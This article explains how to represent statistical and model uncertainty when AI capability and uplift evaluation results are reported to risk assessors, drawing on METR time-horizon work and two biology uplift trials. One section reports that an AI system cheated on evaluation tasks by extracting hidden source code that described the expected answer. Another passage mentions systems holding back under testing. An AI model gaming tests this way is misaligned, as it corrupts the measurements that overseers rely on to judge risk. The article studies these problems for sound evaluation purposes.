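# Representing uncertainty in AI capability and uplift estimates reported to risk assessors

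## What evaluators measure and what risk assessors need to know

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, or what people can do with its help. The system is usually a large language model, which writes text and computer code in response to instructions, or an agent, which combines a language model with software tools to carry out tasks. Developers test their own systems before release, and government institutes and independent organisations test them too. The result is normally a number, such as the share of hacking exercises the system solved, or how much more often novices completed a laboratory procedure with the system than without it.

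That number then goes to a risk assessor, the person or body that turns evaluation results into a judgement of risk for a decision. The assessor may sit on a committee inside the developer or work for a regulator. An evaluator can state how a system did on certain tasks under certain conditions, but the assessor needs to know whether release would lead to harm, how often, and how severe it would be. The evaluator's number is uncertain evidence about that, because another run of the test would have given a somewhat different figure and because the test may not have measured what matters.

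### From a test result to a decision

Test results usually inform decisions through a threshold. A developer's safety framework names a level of capability at which extra safeguards become obligatory, and evaluators test whether a new system has reached it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers respond to the results by adding technical safeguards, restricting access, delaying a release or investigating further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments also rely partly on these results, despite known weaknesses. For example, some tests are so easy for current systems that the scores no longer distinguish one system from another.

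AI evaluation is sometimes confused with risk evaluation, which in risk management standards is the stage at which someone decides whether a risk is acceptable. An AI evaluation informs an earlier stage, risk analysis, in which the assessor estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A framework that goes straight from a test score to a safeguard skips most of that analysis. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects to this shortcut because capability evaluations do not measure risk directly, and it warns of both too much alarm and too little.

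Evaluators mainly report capability estimates and uplift. A capability estimate is a measurement of what an AI system can do, such as its success rate or the length of task it completes half the time. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the AI system and what the same or similar people achieve without it. Researchers often measure uplift by giving one group the AI system and a control group only ordinary internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, discusses this design and its pitfalls.

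Organisations do not agree on what uplift means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one version of a system over another, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly suggests starting from an explicit risk model (a description of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources) and using it to decide which change to measure.

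### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Even with the definition settled, the same result can look alarming or trivial depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Suppose that 1% of unaided novices complete a dangerous task and 4% complete it with an AI system. The success rate has quadrupled, but it has risen by three percentage points, and 96% of the novices using the system still fail. On an easier task, a rise from 40% to 70% is a larger difference, at 30 percentage points, but a smaller ratio, at 1.75.

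| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 30 |
| Easier task | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 points | 300 |

By ratio the hard task shows the larger uplift, and by difference the easier one does, by a factor of ten.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio of aided to unaided performance as the main measure. The ratio has no units, so an assessor can compare a study that counts correct answers with one that counts items processed per minute. Non-specialists can also easily understand "five times as much". When the unaided group achieves nothing, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

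The flag can be misleading in a small study. If the true unaided success rate is 1%, a control group of 20 people will have no successes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A single chance success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. If the AI group also has 20 people and the AI system has no effect, this happens in about 15% of studies. The ratio also has a ceiling when the outcome is a success rate, since no rate exceeds 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, but on a task that 40% of people manage unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, even if everyone succeeds with the AI system.

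The difference can also mislead. An increase of three percentage points would be concerning if the task were building a weapon, even though it sounds like noise. Which measure an assessor needs depends on what they already know. An assessor with a trustworthy figure for how many attacks succeed today can multiply it by the ratio, provided that today's attackers resemble the control group. An assessor with an estimate of the number of attempts needs the difference. An evaluator who reports both underlying rates, 1% and 4%, lets either assessor calculate the measure they need. Neither the ratio nor the difference alone is enough to recover the rates.

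### Score, success rate, effect on users, and risk

Reports often conflate four quantities: the test score, the system's true success rate on tasks of that kind, the effect on real users, and the resulting risk.

Evaluators observe only the score directly. If the AI system solved 60 of 100 exercises, the score is 60%, with no uncertainty apart from marking errors. The score estimates the true success rate, which is the share of exercises the system would solve across the whole pool of similar ones from which those 100 came. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a closely related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of questions like them. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must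 allow for the chance selection of questions in the test. When NIST analysed 22 AI systems on three common tests, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a headline that one system "beats" another may be supported only for the questions in the test.

A system's effect on its users can't be inferred from how it performs on its own, because a novice may not recognise a wrong answer and an expert may need only one missing step. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system, so that a reader can tell real collaboration from a person passing on the machine's output. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless stand-in tasks, which adds another gap between what they measure and what risk assessors need to know. Vaccaro and colleagues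 propose accepting a stand-in once it predicts performance on similar tasks well enough, and suggest requiring it to account for more than 25% of the variation. A task can meet this modest threshold and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Risk is even further removed from what evaluators measure. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition from risk science, "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something people value. Success rates and uplift figures include neither the probability nor the severity of harm. Even if the trial was exactly right that the novices' success rate goes from 1% to 4%, the added harm depends on how many people attempt the task. If 200 people a year attempt it,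 the expected number of successes rises from two to eight. If two people a year attempt it, the expected number rises from 0.02 to 0.08, which is roughly one extra success every 17 years. The uplift is the same in both cases, but the expected number of extra successes differs a hundredfold, and a risk estimate would also need to account for how much harm each success would cause.

AI may also change the number of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which criminal groups use AI to harvest email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages for ransomware attacks on small firms. Because the work takes less skill and time, attacks can become more frequent as well as more successful. If attempts in the example doubled from 200 to 400 while the success rate quadrupled, successes would rise from two to sixteen. A trial with recruited volunteers cannot measure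 such an increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people try.

Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". The results leave out who wants to do harm, what those people can already do, and what stands in their way. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, adds the conditions of access and the platform through which people reach the system. An assessor has to get all this information elsewhere, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine it with test results.

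### Randomness and ignorance

An assessor can be unsure because an outcome is random or because they lack knowledge about it. Specialists call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin. Before he flips it, most people put the probability of heads at one half. After he flips it, looks at it and covers it, they hesitate but usually still say "50–50", although the result is now fixed and they just don't know it.

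Extra data can improve the estimated distribution of outcomes, but the variability itself remains (*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, 2026). Ten thousand flips will show whether a coin is biased, and by how much, but the next flip will still be random.

Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of knowledge often lead to the same probability for a single event, but they can lead to very different probabilities for repeated events. For example, System A might succeed at a certain break-in half the time, at random, on each attempt, while System B either always succeeds or always fails, and the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. For one attempt, the probability of success is 50% for both systems. Over ten attempts, System A is nearly certain to succeed at least once (probability 1,023/1,024), but the probability for System B is still 50%. One more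 test would reveal whether System B always succeeds or always fails, but it would add almost nothing to what the evaluator knows about System A. A report that gives only "50%" for each system therefore omits information an assessor would need to choose between adding safeguards now and testing again first.

However, the line between randomness and ignorance depends on the analysis. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the labels "functional rather than metaphysical" and describes the boundary as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) likewise holds that a source of uncertainty can be aleatory in one analysis and epistemic in another. Suppose that 10% of the volunteers in a trial complete a task. Without further information, who succeeds looks like chance. The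 evaluator then learns that half the volunteers were trained biologists, and that 19% of the biologists succeeded compared with 1% of the others. Part of the apparent randomness was therefore ignorance about training. An assessor worried about an untrained attacker needs the 1% figure, while one who expects the same mix of people as in the trial can use the 10% figure and treat the remaining variation as chance.

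Similarly, no one can correctly sort uncertainty under the NIST distinction until someone has stated the claim. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to a claim about these 100 questions, but it is one of the main sources of randomness in a claim about all questions of that kind.

### Distributions, averages and intervals

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. Its cumulative distribution function, F(x) = P(X ≤ x), gives the probability that the quantity is at most x. Suppose the yearly loss from some misuse has a 90% chance of being zero, a 9% chance of being $1 million and a 1% chance of being $100 million. Then F(0) is 0.90, F($1 million) is 0.99 and F($100 million) is 1. The chance of losing more than $1 million is 1 − 0.99, or 1%. When the evidence does not determine the cumulative distribution function exactly, a probability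 box gives lower and upper bounds on it.

The expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.09 × $1 million plus 0.01 × $100 million, or $1.09 million. More than 90% of that comes from the $100 million loss, which has a 1% chance of happening, and the actual loss in any year would never be $1.09 million.

An average can hide what a risk assessor cares about. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a US employment rule that treats hiring as unfair when one group's selection rate is below 0.8 of the most successful group's rate. When the expected ratio is 0.85, more variability raises the chance of an unfair outcome by over 60%, but when it is 0.75, more variability lowers that chance because it moves some outcomes to 0.8 or above.

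An interval shows how far an estimate might be from the truth. For 60 successes in 100 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100), or about 50% to 70%. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the test many times with 100 fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 50% and 70%, although readers commonly interpret it that way.

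The guarantee also does not hold if the assumptions behind the formula are wrong. Spiegelhalter gives the example of a large trial of a steroid for COVID-19 patients, in which the stated confidence level assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same chance of survival. Neither assumption was strictly true, but the benefit was large enough for the conclusion to hold anyway. A marginal result would have needed checking under other assumptions.

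Given the evidence, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside a 95% credible interval, which is the interpretation readers want. Calculating the interval requires a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the test. An analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would get an interval of about 50% to 69% from the same 60 successes, almost the same as the confidence interval. A sceptic whose prior was equivalent to having seen 30 successes in 100 earlier tasks would get about 38% to 52%. Both calculations are correct, but an assessor who sees only one of the intervals cannot tell how much of it came from the test and how much from the prior.

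Both kinds of interval, as calculated here, concern the success rate on tasks like those in the test. If the evaluator ran 10,000 such tasks and the score stayed at 60%, the confidence interval would shrink to 59–61%. The assessor would still not know how many people will attempt the real task, or whether the test tasks resemble it.

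## Why error bars on an evaluation cover only part of the uncertainty

The gap between an estimate and the quantity a risk assessor needs has two parts:

estimate − quantity needed = (estimate − long-run average of the test) + (long-run average of the test − quantity needed)

A standard confidence interval covers only experimental variability, meaning the differences between runs, tasks and participants and the sampling error they cause. A larger test reduces this sampling error but not model error, which the interval leaves out.

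Suppose an AI system would solve 60% of tasks like those in the test, but only 45% of the tasks that real attackers face. With 100 test tasks, the evaluator's 95% confidence interval will contain 45% about 13 times in 100. With 1,000 tasks it will almost never contain 45%, because the interval will be narrower and close to 60%. An assessor who reads the interval as uncertainty about real attacks is therefore more likely to be misled by the larger test.

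### Where model error comes from

Much of the evidence on model error concerns one capability estimate, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

The tasks in a test may not represent the work that matters. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, well specified and much "cleaner" than paid work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's research, so a time horizon probably overstates what they can do in an ordinary job. An uplift trial can err in either direction, because a harmless stand-in task may omit the hardest step or leave participants without help that a real attacker would have.

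Even a test without users may depend on unrepresentative participants. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and measures task difficulty by how long they take. Because they lack background knowledge for each task, METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in their own job. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, objects that the sample of people is also very small and biased.

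Under-elicitation means measuring less than an AI system can do, because the prompting or tools are weak or the system holds back. It lowers estimates, and a single failure can lower several inputs to a risk model at once. In an uplift trial, it is harder to say what counts as an error. If novices don't know what to ask, the trial understates how much the AI system could help a skilled user, but its estimate may be accurate for other novices.

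The scoring rule determines what counts as success. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when the whole result is graded for quality instead of checked automatically.

Analysts also have to turn raw results into a headline figure by fitting a statistical model, which may fit badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, gives an early example. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, although the system had succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

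Finally, the tested AI system becomes outdated. A careful trial can easily take nine months from its first session to publication. One of the original time-horizon study's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study appeared, though the same author thinks many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

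### Two uplift studies with different answers

In February 2026, two research groups published studies of whether AI helps novices with biology. One found no significant effect on its main outcome, and the other reported that novices with AI were more than four times as accurate as those without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble a longer biological procedure, using non-hazardous substitutes. They had objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Both groups had the internet, and one also had three developers' leading AI systems, with safety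 classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time.

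That isn't strong evidence that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they devised afterwards. It gave a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

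*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 novices who worked at computers on eight sets of questions and exercises. Ten of them, from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding exercises and had AI either throughout or not at all. Participants had up to 13 hours for some exercises. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

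| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Physical laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per exercise |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Comparison | Random assignment to AI or internet only | Ten people alternated; 47 had one condition each |
| AI systems | Mid-2025 systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Mostly the same generation, from the same developers |
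| Outcome | Share of people who completed three tasks | Accuracy of answers and exercises |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Headline ratio | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of success rates. Zhang and colleagues label the interval an odds-ratio interval, and a rise from 5% to 17% is a ratio of only 3.4. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 5% success rate is odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a success rate of 18%, which is close to 17% and about 3.6 times the starting rate. An assessor who multiplied the success rate itself by 4.16 would overstate the effect, and the error would grow with the starting rate. From a starting rate of 40%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives 73%, while multiplying the rate gives an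 impossible 166%.

### How much of the gap chance can explain

Comparing the two studies on the odds scale gives a rough check of whether they could have measured the same effect and differed only by chance. On that scale, the main result of Hong and colleagues is 0.78, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 5.3. Combining their sampling errors gives that factor a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 22. If the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

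The pooled result of about 1.4 is a fairer comparison because it uses more of the laboratory data. The 3.6-fold rise in accuracy is 2.5 times that result, with an interval of about 1.2 to 5.3. A gap that large would again arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it, since both sets of results are compatible with true effects that differ by only 20% or 30%. These calculations are approximate because only nine people completed the main laboratory outcome, and ten people answered all the written questions in the other study. If the analysis treated one person's answers as more independent than they were, the interval around 4.16 is too narrow and chance could account for even more of the gap.

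There was little reason to expect the two numbers to match, because one is the share of people who completed a series of physical procedures and the other is the accuracy of answers and code. A person can learn the next step from an AI system and still contaminate the sample. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was handling materials.

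The age of the AI systems explains little of the gap, because both studies used systems of roughly the same generation. Under-elicitation affected both studies. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task the researchers checked. In the computer study, the AI systems alone usually outscored the novices using them. On one question set, the best system scored 0.605 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.422.

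The choice of task and scoring rule matters more, and its effect is visible within each study. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on one set of troubleshooting questions rose more than fivefold with AI, from 0.051 to 0.277. On a long design exercise, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without, 0.534 against 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, and they suspect this removed the need for the help AI would have provided.

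Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and the estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The trial therefore shows some uplift in progress, even though it shows none in completed work. Setting the pass mark also involved judgement, which no confidence interval covers. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, the researchers reasonably lowered the mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of a key material.

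Neither study directly measures what a biosecurity assessor needs. The laboratory trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, two steps that would make a real project harder. It also banned study outside the sessions and stopped after eight weeks, limits a real attacker would not face. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### One AI system, three time horizons

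Scoring had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

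The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval under the standard rule spans a factor of eight and excludes both other estimates. Running the test again would narrow the interval around each estimate without reducing the disagreement among them.

Each rule also has a known weakness. Counting cheating as failure understates the system's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success equates finding a loophole with doing the work, although an assessor worried about hacking might consider finding loopholes a dangerous capability in itself. Discarding these attempts assumes the rest are typical, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable system.

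METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This judgement, the one that mattered for risk, rested mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

### What the fitted curve contributes

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the assumed probability that the AI system succeeds is

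P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. To get the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its groups of similar tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. This captures luck in which tasks of these kinds ended up in the test. It cannot capture kinds of task that the test doesn't include, or the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

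In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its modelling assumptions matter. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic system that then had the longest time horizon, at about 12 hours.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of two either way; already in the interval |
| Shape of the curve | Reductions of up to 35% for recent AI systems |
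| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually 5–10% either way; a 40% reduction for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in human completion times | Perhaps a 30% reduction for leading AI systems; anything from none to 60% is possible |
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting method | Reductions of up to 20% for recent AI systems |

The analysis also showed that better performance can lower the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed a few very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

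METR found that most reasonable alternative analysis choices gave estimates inside the existing confidence intervals, which partly contradicts the claim that error bars miss model error. But the intervals were wide because the test had only about 230 tasks. Several times as many tasks would have narrowed them, and some of the alternative estimates would probably have fallen outside. Most of the alternatives also lowered the estimate for recent AI systems, so the error is not evenly spread around the headline figure. Leaving out the public tasks and correcting for errors in human times reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published number, although METR stresses how uncertain that correction is.

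Even a correct time horizon can mislead a reader who assumes that every tenfold increase is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement in an AI system than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

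### Can a better test remove the error?

Much of this looks like a reason for better tests. Evaluators should more often recruit people who resemble the likely attackers, train them to use AI well, choose realistic tasks, fix the scoring rules in advance and test the newest AI system. Each of these would help. Random assignment already protects the laboratory trial from one serious error, because any differences between the two groups at the start can only have arisen by chance.

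METR published its newest capability results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks to its test and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The older tasks alone would not have shown this weakness.

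Better design doesn't remove all the uncertainty, as the new tasks also show. A computer program can't score open-ended tasks reliably, so METR had its own employees score them, and the results now depend on their judgment. Longer tasks also cost more, which limits how many a test can include. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. A longer uplift trial would be more realistic, but its results would apply to older AI systems. Uplift trials would also still need harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

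Uncertainty that the error bars leave out has to be bounded by judgement or checked against real outcomes. METR used judgement in its review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of test results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true acceleration. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. More data from the same index would not settle either doubt.

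The wider range represents the uncertainty more honestly, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Judgement can also be badly wrong. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The observed rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The predicted ratio of success with AI to success without it was 2.25, and the main result was 0.79. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, but a risk assessor relying on the forecast would have expected about five times as many successes with AI as the trial recorded.

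Checking against outcomes is better where it's possible. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts and extrapolations from time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. This is the right kind of comparison, but it has its own model error because staff choose which tasks to give to AI and the companies choose which data to publish. It also tests the forecasts more directly than it tests the measurements behind them.

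Assessors have hardly any outcomes against which to check evaluations of the worst harms. They can validate a test of routine programming against actual programming work, but for a rare catastrophe they can at best validate tests of some of the steps that lead to it.

### Why an average hides the disagreement

Averaging the conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a figure that doesn't correspond to any way of scoring the test. If the highest estimate is taken as 270 hours, the arithmetic mean is 117 hours. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is 60 hours.

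If extra safeguards were required for AI systems with a time horizon above 100 hours, this system would be far over the limit when cheating counts as success and far below it under METR's standard rule. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is over the limit and the geometric mean is under it, so the choice of average would determine whether the safeguards applied. An assessor who saw only the average would not learn that the real question was whether to count cheating as success.

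Averaging studies can make the result look more certain. The usual method weights each study by its precision. For the two biology studies, this gives an odds ratio of about 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.4. On the logarithmic scale used to combine ratios, that interval is narrower than either study's own. The computer study receives 89% of the weight because its estimate has less sampling error, but sampling error has no bearing on whether answering questions at a computer or working in a laboratory better represents the danger.

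A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, is a partial remedy. A common version gives an odds ratio of about 2.0 with an interval from 0.4 to 10. The width of that interval at least shows that something is wrong, but two studies are far too few to estimate how much true effects vary, and the central figure is still an average of two different quantities.

Weights can be legitimate when they express how likely each alternative is to be right. If an assessor had good grounds for thinking that METR's standard rule was three times as likely as the others to predict real-world performance, it would make sense to weight it accordingly. Equal weights express the belief that the alternatives are equally likely to be right, and evaluators often adopt them without evidence for that belief. Reporting 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, each next to its rule for counting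 cheating, lets the assessor decide which rule fits the risk in question.

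## Interval probabilities and probability boxes

When the evidence supports several answers and gives no basis for weighting them, an evaluator can report bounds instead of an average. For a single event, such as a novice completing a task, the bounds form an interval probability. The lower bound is the smallest probability compatible with the evidence, and the upper bound is the largest. The interval is an ordinary probability if the bounds are equal, and it runs from 0 to 1 under complete ignorance.

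The width of a probability interval shows how well founded the estimate is. An evaluator might give a probability of 0.5 both to heads on a coin that has been tossed thousands of times and to an AI system's success on an untested kind of task. The interval for the coin is very narrow, while the interval for the AI system runs from 0 to 1.

### Lower and upper probability

The simplest way to read the bounds is as limits on an unknown frequency. For example, bounds of 10% and 30% on the share of novices who would finish a task mean that the true share is a fixed number in that range, but the evidence is too weak to show exactly what it is.

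The statistician Peter Walley gave a second reading, in terms of betting, which also works for events that can happen only once. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, summarise it. The lower probability of an event is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The upper probability is one minus the lower probability that the event does not happen:

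upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A)

Suppose an assessor would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a new AI system doubles novices' output, and up to 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. The lower probability of doubling is 0.20 and the upper probability is 1 − 0.50, or 0.50. At prices between 20 and 50 cents, the assessor neither buys nor sells the first ticket, which is not irrational. The lower probabilities of doubling and not doubling add up to 0.70, and the remaining 0.30 reflects how much the evidence leaves unresolved.

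### From one event to a whole distribution

Assessors usually care about more than one threshold. They may want to know how many users an AI system helps at all, how many it makes twice as productive and how many five times. A probability box, or p-box, gives an interval probability for every such threshold at once. It consists of two cumulative distribution functions, with the true one, F, somewhere between them:

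F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x) for every x

On a graph of cumulative probability against x, both functions rise from 0 to 1. F_high is the left edge of the box because it reaches any given probability at a smaller value of x, and F_low is the right edge. The probability that the quantity exceeds x is at least 1 − F_high(x) and at most 1 − F_low(x).

Any non-decreasing function between the edges of a probability box is a possible distribution. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, point out that the box gives no basis for preferring one to another. If the edges coincide, the box is an ordinary probability distribution. If the left edge jumps from 0 to 1 at one value and the right edge does so at a higher value, we know only that the quantity lies between those two values.

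### A worked uplift example

In a hypothetical trial, 36 people each work through two comparable sets of exercises, one with an AI system and one without. Each person's uplift is the number of exercises they finish per hour with the AI system divided by the number without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. The analyst assumes that the ratio is log-normally distributed across people, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution.

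The evidence only narrows the two parameters of that distribution to ranges. The mean of the base-10 logarithm, μ, lies between 0.05 and 0.40, so the median user's ratio lies between 1.12 (10^0.05) and 2.51 (10^0.40). The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, lies between 0.1 and 0.2. About two thirds of users have ratios within one standard deviation of the median, which is a factor of 1.26 if σ is 0.1 and 1.58 if σ is 0.2.

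The probability that a user's ratio exceeds 2 is

P(ratio > 2) = 1 − Φ((0.301 − μ) / σ)

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2 and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The analyst calculates this for each combination of extreme parameters.

| μ | σ | (0.301 − μ) / σ | P(ratio > 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.105 |
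| 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.839 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.690 |

The probability therefore lies between about 0.006 and 0.84. The four combinations are enough to find these bounds because the probability always rises with μ and, for any given μ, moves in only one direction as σ grows. A single central distribution, with μ at 0.225 and σ at 0.15, gives 0.31.

Repeating the calculation at every threshold traces the whole box. The left edge uses the lowest mean, with the larger σ below that mean and the smaller σ above it. The right edge uses the highest mean, with the smaller σ below it and the larger σ above. Together, the edges are made from pieces of four curves. Ferson and colleagues recommend this approach for about two dozen common families of distribution. Some families need only two curves. For example, if a quantity is uniformly distributed with a minimum between 1 and 2 and a maximum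 between 5 and 6, the left edge is the uniform distribution from 1 to 5 and the right edge is the one from 2 to 6.

| Uplift ratio above | Lower probability | Central distribution | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 | almost 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
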